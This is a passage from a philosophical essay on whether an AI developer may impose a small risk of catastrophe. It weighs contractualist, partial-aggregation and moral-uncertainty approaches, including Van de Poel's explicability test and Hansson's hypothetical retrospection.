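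In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, the law professor Barbara Fried (2015) argues that neither version gives contractualists what they want. She says the ex ante version "proves too little". When risks and benefits are spread evenly, each person will prefer whatever maximises their own expected well-being, which is roughly what maximises the total, so contractualism gives the same answers as the adding up it was meant to replace. The ex post version "proves too much", because someone who knew in advance that they would die as a result would reject almost any useful activity, such as building a bridge to ease traffic. Fried concludes that for ordinary accidental harm we cannot avoid adding up harms and benefits across people.

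Sophia Reibetanz, another contractualist, limits the ex post version to cases where we know that somebody will be harmed. In all other cases, people's complaints depend on their prospects. This gives the victim of the roulette wheel a full complaint, but even a tiny chance that nobody will be harmed changes which rule applies. If a coin toss will benefit one person and harm another, someone is sure to be harmed, but not if the coin could land on its edge and harm neither. Steuwer points out that such a remote possibility shouldn't change what we may do. Reibetanz's limit also has an odd effect on catastrophes. A release certain to kill one unknown person would be open to a complaint about certain death, while a release with a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone would be open only to complaints about a 1 in 100,000 chance of death.

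A less fragile approach is to discount every ex post complaint by the chance that the harm will not happen. Suppose that, instead of the wheel, each of the 40 million Californians faces a separate gun with an independent 1 in 40 million chance of firing. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one person will die, a 26 percent chance that at least two will and an 8 percent chance that at least three will. Whoever turns out to be worst off therefore has a complaint equal to 63 percent of a death, the second worst off has one equal to 26 percent, and so on.

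Steuwer shows that this approach makes the verdict depend on who decides. Suppose polluted water will cause every Californian to lose a little finger unless the authorities add a chemical, which gives each person an independent 1 in 40 million chance of dying. Across the whole state, the 63 percent chance that at least one person will die outweighs the loss of a finger, so the state government may not add the chemical. Santa Barbara County has about 450,000 residents, and the chance that any of them will die is slightly over 1 percent, so the county may add it. If every other local authority is as small, they may all add the chemical even though the state may not, and each resident's risk and benefit are the same in both cases.

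Korbinian Rüger, in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, still prefers the ex post approach because he thinks the ex ante approach has worse implications. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to combine the two by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they have to live under.

### Doomed and luckless victims

Steuwer defends a form of ex ante contractualism that adopts part of the ex post concern for unknown victims. He distinguishes victims whose fate is already settled when the decision is made from those whose fate is still open. In another of Otsuka's cases, either Bob loses a leg or a dust cloud kills the one Californian with a certain genetic predisposition. Nobody knows who that person is, but their risk of death from the cloud is 100 percent. Steuwer calls such a victim doomed and holds that their complaint outweighs Bob's. He calls the victim of the roulette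 wheel luckless, because before the spin each person at risk has only a 1 in 40 million chance of being the victim, and so he would spin the wheel.

Steuwer's best example is a story about an Allied air base in the Second World War, though Anatol Rapoport, the source of the story, could not vouch for it. Only one pilot in four survived his missions. Under an alternative plan, half the pilots, chosen by lot, would carry extra bombs instead of the fuel for the flight home. They would certainly die, but the other half would stay behind and survive. The base rejected the plan. Steuwer explains this by the difference between giving a man a poor chance and sending him to certain death. The draw would have improved every pilot's prospects, but the plan fails Frick's Decomposition Test when the doomed pilots take off.

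The view is harder to accept if the roulette wheel drops ten balls instead of one. Ten people will die, but each Californian's risk is still only 1 in 4 million, so Steuwer would save Bob's leg. In defense, he notes that no Californian could refuse to call an ambulance for Bob just because it had a 1 in 4 million chance of running them over. He also allows that with enough statistical victims, morality may require us to set contractualism aside, much as many people would violate a right to prevent a catastrophe. That exception seems sensible, but contractualism doesn't determine how many victims it would take.

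It is also unclear how to apply Steuwer's distinction to a new AI system. If the danger comes from a hidden flaw that may or may not exist, then at release either everyone is doomed or nobody is. But no one is known to be doomed, unlike the Californian with the genetic predisposition.

### Applying the test to the standard case

Suppose first that the benefits are spread evenly, so that anyone alive could be among the 200,000. Everyone then has the same prospects as Harsanyi's choosers, with a 2.5 in 100,000 chance of dying if the developer waits and a 1 in 100,000 chance if it releases. On the ex ante version, the developer may release, because everyone has a complaint against waiting and nobody has one against release. Release stops being in each person's interest once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 40,000. Maximising expected value favours waiting above the same threshold, which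 illustrates Fried's point that the view "proves too little".

Now suppose the 200,000 people saved will all come from the 400 million with a certain disease. Each of these patients has a 1 in 2,000 chance of being saved by the release, or 50 in 100,000. The other 7.6 billion people now have a complaint, because they get a 1 in 100,000 chance of death and nothing in return. But each patient's complaint against waiting is 49 times as strong, so the comparison still favors release.

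| Who could be among the 200,000 | Strongest complaint against waiting | Strongest complaint against release | Highest acceptable chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone alive | 1.5 in 100,000 | None | 1 in 40,000 |
| One person in twenty | 49 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| 200,000 known patients | 99,999 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 |

Giving the benefits to fewer people therefore makes release easier to justify, even though 95 percent of humanity then has nothing to gain. In the one-in-twenty case, the developer could run a 1 in 4,000 risk of extinction, accepting 2 million expected deaths to save 200,000 people. If the patients were known, it could run any risk up to 1 in 2, even to save a single patient, because the number of people saved doesn't count. A contractualist could give complaints about being killed more weight than complaints about not being saved.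 In the one-in-twenty case, however, the developer would have to wait only if a death caused counted at least 25 times as much as a death not prevented.

Scanlon's Losers don't change this result. They could reject a principle if an alternative would leave nobody nearly as badly off, but in the standard case the alternative is waiting, which leaves 200,000 people dead.

The ex post version with discounting also favours release. If the developer waits, some people will certainly die, while after a release the worst-off person has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Without discounting, the strongest complaint on each side is a death. Scanlon argues separately that the number of people affected can break such ties. If that argument applies here, 8 billion possible deaths outweigh 200,000, and the developer must wait however small the chance of catastrophe, as under maximin.

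Counting future people reversed the result under expected value, but it does not do so when the risk must be justified to each person. Even if 10¹⁶ future people could complain, none would have a stronger complaint than a healthy person alive today. It is doubtful that they could complain at all, because extinction would prevent them from ever existing. Zameska (2025) argues in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* that contractualists owe justification only to actual people. The end of humanity also cannot count as a loss in its own right, because people may complain only about what happens to them.

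### One disaster or many separate deaths

Steuwer adds a case to Otsuka's series in which everyone shares the same fate. The government can stop the comet by releasing a gas that has a 1 in 40 million chance of turning toxic and killing every Californian. The wheel, the guns and the gas all give each person the same risk and have the same expected number of deaths, but the discounted ex post complaints differ enormously:

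| Case | What could happen | Complaint of the worst-off Californian |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | Exactly one person dies | Certain death |
| Guns | Each person separately lives or dies | 63 percent chance of death |
| Gas | Everyone dies or nobody does | 1 in 40 million chance of death |

Discounting therefore makes a single disaster count for less, and the method is stricter about a release that kills 80,000 people than about one that might kill everyone. In a variant of the standard case, release would save the 200,000 patients from losing a leg, not from dying. If each of the 8 billion people faced an independent 1 in 100,000 risk of death, about 80,000 would almost certainly die, and the ex post version would forbid release because a death outweighs the loss of a leg. If the same risk came from one disaster that would kill everyone, the strongest complaint against release would concern only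 a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, and the developer could go ahead.

Dropping the discount would create other problems. In *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk*, the philosopher Emma Curran (2022) gives the example of a new flight path over a small island, where there is a tiny chance that a plane will crash and kill an inhabitant. She explains that an undiscounted complaint of death would outweigh any convenience to travellers, so the flights could never be justified. Readers have wondered why a death that never happens should create an ex post complaint. The answer given in the comments on *Summary*, a forum post about Curran's paper, is that waiting to see who dies doesn't help anyone decide.

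Steuwer thinks the gas case is a problem for the ex post version. Its defenders want both to discount complaints and to treat cases alike when the expected number of deaths is the same. They can do both only by adding up the 40 million tiny complaints about the gas. But then it is hard to explain why the football viewers' complaints shouldn't be added up against Jones. If they refuse to add up complaints, they neglect statistical victims, the same fault they find in the ex ante version.

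Curran replies that two risks with the same expected deaths need not be treated the same, because expected numbers matter to her only as a guide to what will probably happen. If the risks were independent, a developer that waited could tell the patients that about 80,000 other people would otherwise have died. But if the risk were of a single disaster, the developer would have to tell them that almost certainly nobody else would have died had it gone ahead.

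Zameska reaches a similar conclusion using the undiscounted ex post version. Suppose you must either fire a revolver at someone, with one bullet in its six chambers, or destroy a box that has a one-sixth chance of containing a person. Zameska would destroy the box, because the person facing the revolver certainly exists and is owed a justification, whereas the box may be empty. The same reasoning seems to favour destroying the box even if it has a one-sixth chance of containing a hundred people. Zameska grants that this looks extremely implausible, but blames contractualism's rule against adding complaints together.

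That diagnosis seems right for the discounted version too. Discounting complaints by their probability is harmless if we can also add them up, since 8 billion complaints of 1/100,000 of a death come to 80,000 deaths. If we can't add them, the size of the disaster makes no difference, and the strongest complaint against a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everybody is no stronger than the strongest complaint against the same chance of killing one person.

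The discounted version can even recommend a gamble that everyone would refuse. Suppose the benefits of release are spread evenly but the chance of catastrophe is 40 percent. Each person would then be 16,000 times as likely to die with release as with waiting. But with waiting, some people will certainly die, while with release even the worst-off person has a 60 percent chance of surviving. The strongest complaint is therefore still against waiting. This discredits the discounted ex post version as a complete guide to catastrophic risk, at least while it forbids adding different people's complaints together.

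### Curran's argument about catastrophic risk

Curran's main case is about preventing a catastrophe, not causing one. A philanthropist named Arthur can pay for treatment that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or he can fund AI safety research. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone there, and the research would halve that risk. On average, the research would save 50 lives, five times as many as the treatment.

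On the ex ante version, each patient has a complaint about near-certain death, while each citizen has a complaint about a risk of 5 in 10 million, so Arthur should treat the patients. The ex post version would favour the research if each citizen's risk were independent, since Arthur could expect about 50 more people to die without it. But here the catastrophe either happens and kills everyone or doesn't happen and kills nobody, so each of the 100 million citizens has a separate complaint, discounted by 99.99995 percent, and none of these outweighs a patient's complaint.

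The complaints would be just as weak if Arthur were creating the risk, apart from any extra weight given to causing harm. Curran's argument is usually a challenge to spending money on preventing catastrophes, but it also makes it easier to justify imposing catastrophic risks.

The most serious objection is that the argument would rule out sensible disaster planning. In Curran, in *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, the example is a city of 10 million people below a volcano that has a 0.05 percent chance of erupting and killing them all. An engineering project would remove the danger and save 5,000 lives on average, but the same money could save one sick man, Donald. Both versions of contractualism favour Donald. Curran admits that this is hard to accept and offers two replies, both of which rely on the ex post version:

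- *Programmes*: A government can justify a whole programme of disaster prevention, because it can expect the programme to save lives at some point even if most individual projects never do.
- *Time*: A method that reliably protects people from eruptions becomes more likely to save lives the longer we wait, because an eruption becomes more likely. Efforts to shape the distant future have a low chance of success for a different reason, which is that we have little control over it.

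Curran acknowledges limits to the appeal to programmes. A programme with a 70 percent chance of saving lives seems worth funding, yet a complaint about a 70 percent chance of death is still weaker than Donald's complaint. Someone could also justify a useless project by attaching it to a successful programme.

Judging a series of AI releases as a single programme also makes it harder to justify. At Aaronson's 2 percent risk per release, each person's complaint, measured by their chance of death, grows from 2 percent for one release to just over 50 percent for 35. A developer that defends its releases one at a time therefore never has to answer the strongest complaint against it.

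Curran doesn't treat her argument as a reason to ignore catastrophes. She thinks that, on a plausible theory, we should save a man from an oncoming train however many passengers this delays, and we may also work on catastrophic risks. She suspects that no theory can consistently support both conclusions.

### Adding up some complaints

Partial aggregation adds up only the relevant complaints. In the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's influential version, a complaint is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest complaint on the other side. Enough lost limbs can therefore outweigh a death, but no number of headaches can.

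What partial aggregation implies for catastrophes depends on whether a small risk of death is relevant when weighed against a certain death. Curran thinks it isn't. Her test is whether a person may avoid the smaller harm if that means letting someone else suffer the greater one. In her example, Harry sees a child choking across a road, and crossing would give him a tiny chance of being killed by a car. Harry must cross, so Curran concludes that tiny risks of death are irrelevant when someone else is likely to die. Partial aggregation then has the same implication for Arthur as before.

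Francis uses the New York lottery to argue that small risks of death are relevant. We should save the 800 New Yorkers instead of Ted, so each New Yorker's complaint about a 1 in 10,000 risk must be relevant to his certain death. Whether a person's complaint is relevant can't depend on how many others share it, or on whether they would all die together. So a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 8 million New Yorkers at once also creates relevant complaints, and we should remove that risk even if it means letting 100 other people die. On this view, Harry's risk is relevant too, but the child's much greater danger outweighs it.

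In the standard case with 200,000 known patients, both approaches permit release, but they set very different limits on the risk. If small risks are irrelevant, the 8 billion complaints count for nothing until the risk is large enough to matter. If that threshold were 1 in 1,000, the developer could run a 1 in 2,000 risk of extinction, with 4 million expected deaths, to save 200,000 people. On Francis's view, the complaints in the standard case add up to 80,000 deaths, and the developer has to wait once the chance of catastrophe exceeds 1 in 40,000. Maximising expected value gives the same limit.

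Francis's view is harder to accept when the benefits are small. A one-in-a-million risk of death is too small to make a broken finger or even a migraine irrelevant. Otherwise, nobody could justify driving to the pharmacy for aspirin. Francis therefore accepts that preventing enough migraines can matter more than preventing the death of one randomly chosen person. He compares this with in-flight entertainment. On a rough calculation that he admits could be far off, manufacturing the screens might cause 100 to 330 deaths a year through air pollution. It is far from obvious that airlines should stop buying them, but that conclusion would be much more plausible if making the screens killed a few known people with a rare allergy.

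By the same reasoning, sparing billions of people a few migraines each could justify a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing everyone. If the release were instead certain to kill one known person, no number of prevented migraines could justify it.

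## Decisions explained by the decision-maker's moral reasons

A developer who understands all these rules and knows every probability may still be unsure what to do because of moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is right. In the standard case, maximising expected value favours release if only people alive today count, and waiting if future people count too. Most versions of contractualism permit release, while the lexicographic rule about avoiding wrongs forbids it.

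In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who can spend £20 on either a restaurant meal or four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the money could do, but not how much she owes to distant strangers. MacAskill and his coauthors think this kind of doubt should be normal, partly because people are overconfident. When people say they are 98 percent certain, they are wrong about 30 percent of the time, and it would be surprising if they did better in ethics.

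Van de Poel asks how someone in this position should decide whether a risk to other people is acceptable. He rejects the best-developed answer, which is to average over the moral theories, largely because he thinks a decision-maker must be able to explain the decision in terms of the moral reasons behind it.

### Averaging over moral theories

MacAskill and colleagues call the strength of the reasons for choosing an option its "choiceworthiness". Each moral theory gives each option a score for choiceworthiness. To find an option's expected choiceworthiness, the decision-maker multiplies each theory's score by their confidence in that theory and adds up the results:

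EC(A) = Σ p(T) × C(A, T)

Here p(T) is the decision-maker's confidence in theory T, and C(A, T) is the choiceworthiness of option A according to T. The formula has the same structure as expected value, with moral theories in place of outcomes.

Averaging is attractive mainly because it takes account of how much is at stake according to each theory. Suppose a doctor must choose between three drugs and thinks chimpanzees' welfare is as likely to matter morally as not. The first drug is permissible if their welfare doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does. The second is the reverse. The third is slightly wrong either way. MacAskill and colleagues think she should choose the third, even though she is certain it is slightly wrong, because either of the others might be extremely wrong.

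Van de Poel applies the method, with invented scores, to a government's decision about a COVID-19 lockdown. For simplicity, he assumes the government knows what each option would lead to and is unsure only how to judge the options. It has some confidence in each of three theories: a utilitarian theory, a social justice theory that gives special weight to the most vulnerable, and a libertarian theory that permits restrictions on freedom only against imminent danger.

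| Option | Utilitarian (0.3) | Social justice (0.5) | Libertarian (0.2) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 |

Full lockdown wins with a sum of 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = 31. But two of the three theories rank it last, and the government has as much confidence in those two together as in the one that ranks it first.

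### The missing common scale

A moral theory can rank options, and perhaps imply that one gap between them is twice as large as another, without determining how its gaps compare with another theory's. Suppose we write the libertarian scores as 90, 7.5 and 0 instead of 60, 5 and 0. The libertarian ranking and the relative sizes of the gaps stay the same, but the option of no lockdown now scores 32 and beats full lockdown. Van de Poel's first objection to averaging is that it requires a common scale, which moral theories don't provide.

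The same thing happens in the standard case. Suppose the developer has 0.6 confidence in a theory that scores release at +10 and 0.4 confidence in one that scores it at −x, and both score waiting at 0. Then

EC(release) = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × x = 6 − 0.4x

Release scores higher than waiting if x is below 15, and lower if x is above 15. If the first theory is expected value, the +10 represents a gain of about 120,000 lives. If the second is a theory of rights, release would seriously wrong 8 billion people under that theory, but the theory doesn't specify whether that wrong is as bad as losing 100,000 lives or a million. Neither theory determines x, so the developer can get either result by choosing x.

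Two theories can sometimes be put on a common scale because they share principles, and Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, looks for classes of theories where this is possible. For example, suppose both of the developer's theories give the same value to saving a life, but the second counts a death the developer causes as five times as bad as one it fails to prevent. The first theory then favours release by 120,000 lives, and the second favours waiting by 200,000. The weighted average is 0.6 × 120,000 − 0.4 × 200,000 = −8,000, so the developer should wait. This works because the theories disagree about only one thing. It helps little in choosing between utilitarianism and a Kantian theory that only classifies acts as right or wrong.

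Even when theories share a scale, an improbable one can dominate the average. Suppose the first theory counts only present people and the second gives equal weight to 10¹⁶ future people, so that release has an expected loss of 100 billion lives under the second. A developer who has just over one-in-a-million confidence in the second theory would then have to wait. This is Pascal's mugging with an unlikely moral theory in place of an unlikely threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* warns that even a little confidence in theories with extreme stakes can "hijack" our deliberations.

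MacAskill and colleagues propose that all theories share a single scale of choiceworthiness. Van de Poel replies that even if such a scale exists, it doesn't tell us which numbers to put in the table. Another approach adjusts the scores statistically so that each theory has influence in proportion to its probability. One version makes the gap between the best and worst available options the same for every theory. In the standard case, this makes x equal to 10, and release wins by 6 to 4. But when there are only two options, this version always picks the one whose supporting theories have the higher combined probability, so it ignores the size of the stakes, which was the reason for averaging.

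Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, suggests asking instead how much the decision-maker would want an option, supposing a given theory were true. One person's desires can plausibly be measured on one scale. This may work for Alice and her £20, but it is less suitable for a developer risking other people's lives. A developer who would care only mildly about violating rights, even supposing that people had them, would have a small x and so would be permitted to release.

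### Explaining the result

Van de Poel's second objection is that averaging leaves the decision-maker unable to justify the decision. He considers a decision strongly justified if it is objectively right and the decision-maker can give the right reasons for it. Since that is too much to ask when nobody knows which decision is right, he requires only weak justifiability, the test of explicability by reasons. To pass it, the decision-maker must be able to state the decisive moral reasons, not just describe the procedure.

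If a government justified a full lockdown by telling the public that the option scored 31 and inviting them to check the arithmetic, Van de Poel would find the answer technocratic and unconvincing. He objects that the formula combines the weight of the reasons with degrees of confidence in theories, so nobody can tell how much each reason counted. He accepts weighing reasons against each other, since "there were reasons against this, but the reasons for it were stronger" is a perfectly good justification.

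He considers the reply that people accept procedural justifications elsewhere, such as when a government says it won a vote. He answers that an election has democratic authority, while the averaging procedure belongs to a single decision-maker with private degrees of confidence. A second reply is that making the right decision matters more than being able to explain it. He doubts that averaging makes right decisions more likely, given the missing scale, and thinks other methods can take moral uncertainty seriously without this drawback.

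The objection seems too broad. Barrett and Schmidt (2024), in *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, describe someone with 60 percent confidence in consequentialism and 40 percent in a theory on which killing is very wrong even when it has moderately good consequences. If killing someone would have only marginally better results than refraining, averaging will probably favor refraining. This person can easily explain that the killing might be gravely wrong and that refraining makes the results only slightly worse. The doctor with three drugs can explain her choice in the same way.

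Hicks's argument in *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons* supports treating such explanations as moral reasons. Hicks compares moral uncertainty to other obstacles to doing right, such as a corrupt politician who blocks better laws. We have a reason to remove the politician if we can, and otherwise to look for the next best way to improve the laws. Similarly, people have a reason to resolve their moral uncertainty if they can, and those who can't sometimes have a moral reason to take the morally safer course. Van de Poel himself accepts that moral uncertainty can create new moral reasons, and if it can, somebody who averages can sometimes cite such a reason.

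MacAskill and colleagues give another example that counts against a sharp line between moral and factual uncertainty. Sophie is certain that she shouldn't eat an animal if it is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. Her doubt could be factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about what makes something a person, and she doesn't know which. It would be odd if she had to settle that before she could justify avoiding chicken.

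The lockdown is harder to explain than these cases because the result depends on the exact scores. If the social justice theory had given full lockdown 39 instead of 50, full lockdown would have lost. The government can explain why that theory ranks full lockdown first, but not why the score should be 50 instead of 39. So the second objection largely depends on the first. An average can be explained when there are reasons for the scores, or when any plausible scores would give the same result.

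### Other ways to handle moral uncertainty

Some philosophers think moral uncertainty should not affect what we do. Brian Hedden argues that moral truths, unlike many facts, are accessible in principle, and that ignorance of them is arguably no excuse. Van de Poel replies that these truths may be inaccessible in practice, even to someone who has tried hard to find them.

According to Hicks, Brian Weatherson objects that moral caution shows the wrong motive. A good person rescues a drowning child because the child needs rescuing, not because rescue is the right thing to do. Someone who doesn't value a cow's interests but orders tofu because steak might be wrong cares only about rightness itself, which Weatherson considers a kind of fetishism. Even if this objection holds for private virtue, it seems a poor reason for a developer to disregard the possibility that it is about to wrong 8 billion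 people, since they have more interest in the developer's caution than in the purity of its motives.

A simpler method is to follow whichever theory one finds most credible. In the lockdown example, this is the social justice theory, so the government imposes a full lockdown and can easily explain why. But the method ignores every other theory, and its results depend on how we count theories. MacAskill and colleagues imagine that Sophie is deciding whether to kill one person to save ten. She has 60 percent confidence in utilitarianism, which permits the killing, and 40 percent in a theory that forbids it, so the method permits it. Then she learns that her utilitarianism is two slightly different theories, and she has 30 percent confidence in each. The theory that forbids the killing is now her favourite, although both kinds of utilitarianism permit it. A developer following this method could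 group the theories to get the result it wanted.

The Borda count, a voting method, uses only each theory's ranking of the options. With three options, a theory gives 3 points to its first choice, 2 to its second and 1 to its last. We weight the points by confidence, as before. Partial lockdown wins with 2.3 points, against 2 for full lockdown and 1.7 for none. MacAskill and colleagues recommend a method of this kind for theories that only rank options. Van de Poel objects that adding up the points still assumes that a point from one theory is worth as much as a point from another.

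The standard case also shows a defect in the Borda count. With 0.6 confidence in expected value and 0.4 in a theory of rights that forbids release, release gets 1.6 points and waiting one year gets 1.4. We can then add a third option, waiting two years, which both theories rank below waiting one year.

| Option | Expected value (0.6) | Rights (0.4) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 3 | 1 | 2.2 |
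| Wait one year | 2 | 3 | 2.4 |
| Wait two years | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

Waiting one year now wins. The developer has changed its decision because of an option that neither theory recommends, and it would struggle to explain the change to anybody.

Van de Poel also tries two versions of choosing the option most likely to be right, and one procedure that chooses the option whose worst score under any theory is highest. In the lockdown example, two of the six procedures lead to full lockdown, two to partial lockdown, one to no lockdown, and one to a tie between full and no lockdown. Someone unsure which moral theory is right can hardly be certain which procedure is right, and may seem to need a further procedure to choose among them, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Weatherson considers this regress fatal to the whole project, while others have shown that the procedures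 converge under moderately strong assumptions.

### Deliberating about reasons directly

Van de Poel traces these troubles to two assumptions that the procedures share. The first is that we should work out what each theory recommends before taking moral uncertainty into account. The second is that exactly one theory is right, so being morally uncertain just means dividing one's confidence among the candidates.

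He thinks people can also be morally uncertain about how to apply a theory or how to describe the problem, for example as a question about harm or about autonomy. Defenders of averaging could treat each interpretation or description as a separate theory. They have more difficulty accommodating his other two claims, that moral uncertainty can create new reasons, such as a reason to choose a decision one can later adjust, and that it may call for new moral principles.

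In his alternative, moral theories complement each other by drawing attention to different reasons, all of which may be relevant. The decision-maker tries to fit these reasons into a coherent view. He models this on reflective equilibrium, a method associated with Rawls, in which we adjust our general principles and our judgements about particular cases until they support each other.

In the standard case, a developer using this method would consider the 200,000 people it could save, the 80,000 expected deaths, the lack of consent, the impossibility of repairing the harm, and its doubts about how these compare. It might then look for a third option, such as testing the system further or supplying the new treatments without releasing the system. This is an advantage over the formulas, which only rank the options they are given.

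If no third option exists, the developer still has to decide whether the reasons for release outweigh the reasons against it. Two careful developers, each with coherent principles, could reach opposite conclusions. Van de Poel's method does not require the developer to put the theories on a numerical scale, but the developer must still judge how much a right counts against a life. Van de Poel acknowledges that he has not provided a complete alternative, and he allows that formal methods might still help when no option is acceptable.

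### Expected value as an explanation

A utilitarian can easily pass the explicability test. A developer could say that it released the system because it expected to save about 120,000 more lives than by waiting, and that every life counts equally. This explanation gives a moral reason and an account of why it prevails. Van de Poel's examples of acceptable explanations include that "overall society is better off by accepting" the risks. A developer who waited could also pass the test, by saying that nobody had agreed to bear the danger.

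So the test does not choose between release and waiting in the standard case, and it need not compete with expected value. Expected value is usually a standard for what to decide, while explicability constrains how someone reaches the decision. His objection to averaging over theories therefore does not support objecting to averaging over outcomes. A utilitarian who multiplies deaths by probabilities has already settled on a single moral reason, the value of lives, and uses the probabilities to apply it.

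An appeal to expected value gives a reason if "value" means goodness, as it did for Bernoulli. In the modern version of the rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, utilities are whatever numbers make the formula match a suitably consistent pattern of permissible choices. If an option has the highest utility in this sense, it fits the pattern, but the decision-maker still needs to explain what is good about the pattern.

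The same entry distinguishes a criterion of right, which determines what someone ought to do, from a decision procedure, a method for working that out. A utilitarian can keep expected value as the criterion and adopt explicability as part of the procedure, because officials who must state their reasons may make fewer careless or self-serving decisions. The criterion and the procedure conflict only when the decision-maker cannot explain the option with the highest expected value.

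The test excludes a company's decision to release a system only to beat a competitor, because that is not a moral reason. It also excludes a board's decision to approve a release because a consultant's risk score was green, if the board does not know what the score measures and so cannot give the reasons behind its decision. Excluding such decisions is worthwhile, but a competent company could avoid both failures and still impose an indefensible risk.

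### Fanatics, hunches and committees

The head of a laboratory might sincerely believe that AI deserves to replace humanity, and therefore count the chance of extinction in favour of release. This person can state the reason and explain why it outweighs everything else, so the decision is weakly justifiable. A rival who admits to releasing for profit fails the test. The public would not be reassured that the first person had passed. Unlike Scanlon's test, explicability doesn't depend on whether the people at risk could reasonably reject the reasons.

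Van de Poel presents weak justifiability as a requirement on decisions about risk, and he could add that a decision may meet it and still be wrong. But fanatics are a problem for any view on which a person's moral beliefs help determine what they ought to do. Harman (2015), in *The irrelevance of moral uncertainty*, argues that on such views, being convinced of a false moral view would excuse terrible acts. Sepielli (2017), in *How moral uncertaintism can be both true and interesting*, answers by using the confidence people ought to have in moral views instead of the confidence they actually have. Barrett and Schmidt describe a similar approach, on which high confidence in a deeply racist view may be irrational, but people can rationally divide their confidence among ordinary moral theories in many different ways.

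Such a restriction would exclude the fanatic. However, the decision-maker's own reasons would then no longer be enough. We would also need a separate account of which moral beliefs are reasonable, and the public's protection would depend mostly on that account.

The opposite problem is a sound decision that nobody can explain. Suppose an experienced engineer strongly senses that a system is dangerous but cannot say why. If the board delays the release on her advice, it can still explain that her warnings have usually been right and that billions of lives are at stake. That is enough, because explicability concerns moral reasons and her hunch is about a matter of fact. Deferring to a moral hunch is harder to explain. Suppose a board member is certain that the release would be wrong but cannot say why, and she has a long record of moral judgements that her colleagues eventually came to share.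 If the board simply deferred to her, it could not state its moral reasons for the decision.

Van de Poel doubts that a better chance of being right is worth losing the ability to justify a decision. This seems mistaken when a catastrophe is possible, because most people at risk would presumably prefer safety to a good explanation of why they are in danger. That preference might suggest demanding an explanation only from those who impose a risk. But those who decline to impose one may also have to explain their decision, because in the standard case waiting leads to 200,000 deaths and the families of the dead would want to know the reasons too.

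Groups create a further difficulty, because a group can make a decision without having a reason for it. Suppose a company's three board members agree that release is acceptable only if its benefits outweigh the risk and it respects everyone's rights.

| Member | Do the benefits outweigh the risk? | Does release respect everyone's rights? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Release |
| Second | Yes | No | Wait |
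| Third | No | Yes | Wait |

The board votes two to one to wait. But a majority thinks the benefits outweigh the risk, and a majority thinks release respects everyone's rights. A statement of the views most members hold would therefore support release.

Each member can explain their own vote, but whether this is enough depends on whether the members of a group must have the same reasons. Barrett and Schmidt describe a parallel dispute among political philosophers who think governments may enforce a law only if they can justify it to every reasonable person. "Consensus" theorists count only reasons that everyone shares, while "convergence" theorists allow each person to accept the law for their own reasons. The two members who voted to wait would satisfy the convergence standard between themselves, but not the consensus one. The board could also defend its decision by saying that it held a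 vote. That might be sufficient for a parliament, but the people at risk did not elect the company's board.

Barrett and Schmidt also show that averaging can support public justification. They assume that governments should maximise expected choiceworthiness and conclude that this gives governments a strong, though not absolute, reason to enforce only laws they can justify to all reasonable people. That reason can be outweighed when the moral stakes are high, so on this view a government might be entitled to ban a dangerous release even if some reasonable people rejected the ban.

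### Reasons that change from one decision to the next

A decision-maker can explain each choice in a series and still act foolishly over the whole series. Suppose a developer is equally confident in three moral views about releasing a system. It can release the system to everyone now, release it to a small group first, or wait.

| View | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
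| Save the most lives | Everyone now | Small group | Wait |
| Avoid large risks | Small group | Wait | Everyone now |
| Treat people equally | Wait | Everyone now | Small group |

The developer starts with a plan to release to a small group. Two of its three moral views favour releasing to everyone instead, so it changes the plan. Two views then favour waiting over releasing to everyone, so it changes the plan again. Finally, two views favour a small group over waiting, so the developer returns to its original plan, having wasted months of preparation. At each step, it could give sincere moral reasons that most of its views supported.

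Following one favourite theory can also lead to this sort of trouble. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* shows that the method can prescribe a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory in which the person has any confidence. The Borda count and some statistical ways of constructing a common scale have the same problem. He and Torpman had earlier argued, in *In defence of my favourite theory* (2014), that following one favourite theory gives consistent choices over time without any need to compare theories. Averaging with fixed scores avoids the developer's circle because each option has a single total, and totals cannot run in a circle.

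Someone who wants to rely on explanations instead could require the developer to give a reason the same weight in later decisions unless it can say what has changed. This would also stop a company from citing the lives it could save when it wants to release a system, then citing people's rights when it wants to block a competitor's. Van de Poel's search for coherence could include this requirement, but weak justifiability does not, because it applies to one decision at a time.

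### Defending the decision after a disaster

Imagining having to defend a decision after things have gone wrong can make deliberation more demanding. *Hypothetical Retrospection* (Hansson, 2007) develops this idea into a method, which van de Poel suggests adapting to moral uncertainty. Hansson starts from the observation that companies almost never say afterwards that an accident was an acceptable part of a policy that maximised expected value. They admit they should have done more, or they blame someone else. Investigators likewise ask how to prevent another accident rather than whether the first one was worth the risk.

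The method has three steps:

1. For each option, imagine the different ways the future could develop after choosing it.
2. Look for the future in which the choice would be hardest to defend. Judge the choice there by the moral values you hold now and by the information you had when you made it.
3. Choose an option that is morally acceptable from the standpoint of every such future. If there isn't one, choose the option whose worst case is least unacceptable.

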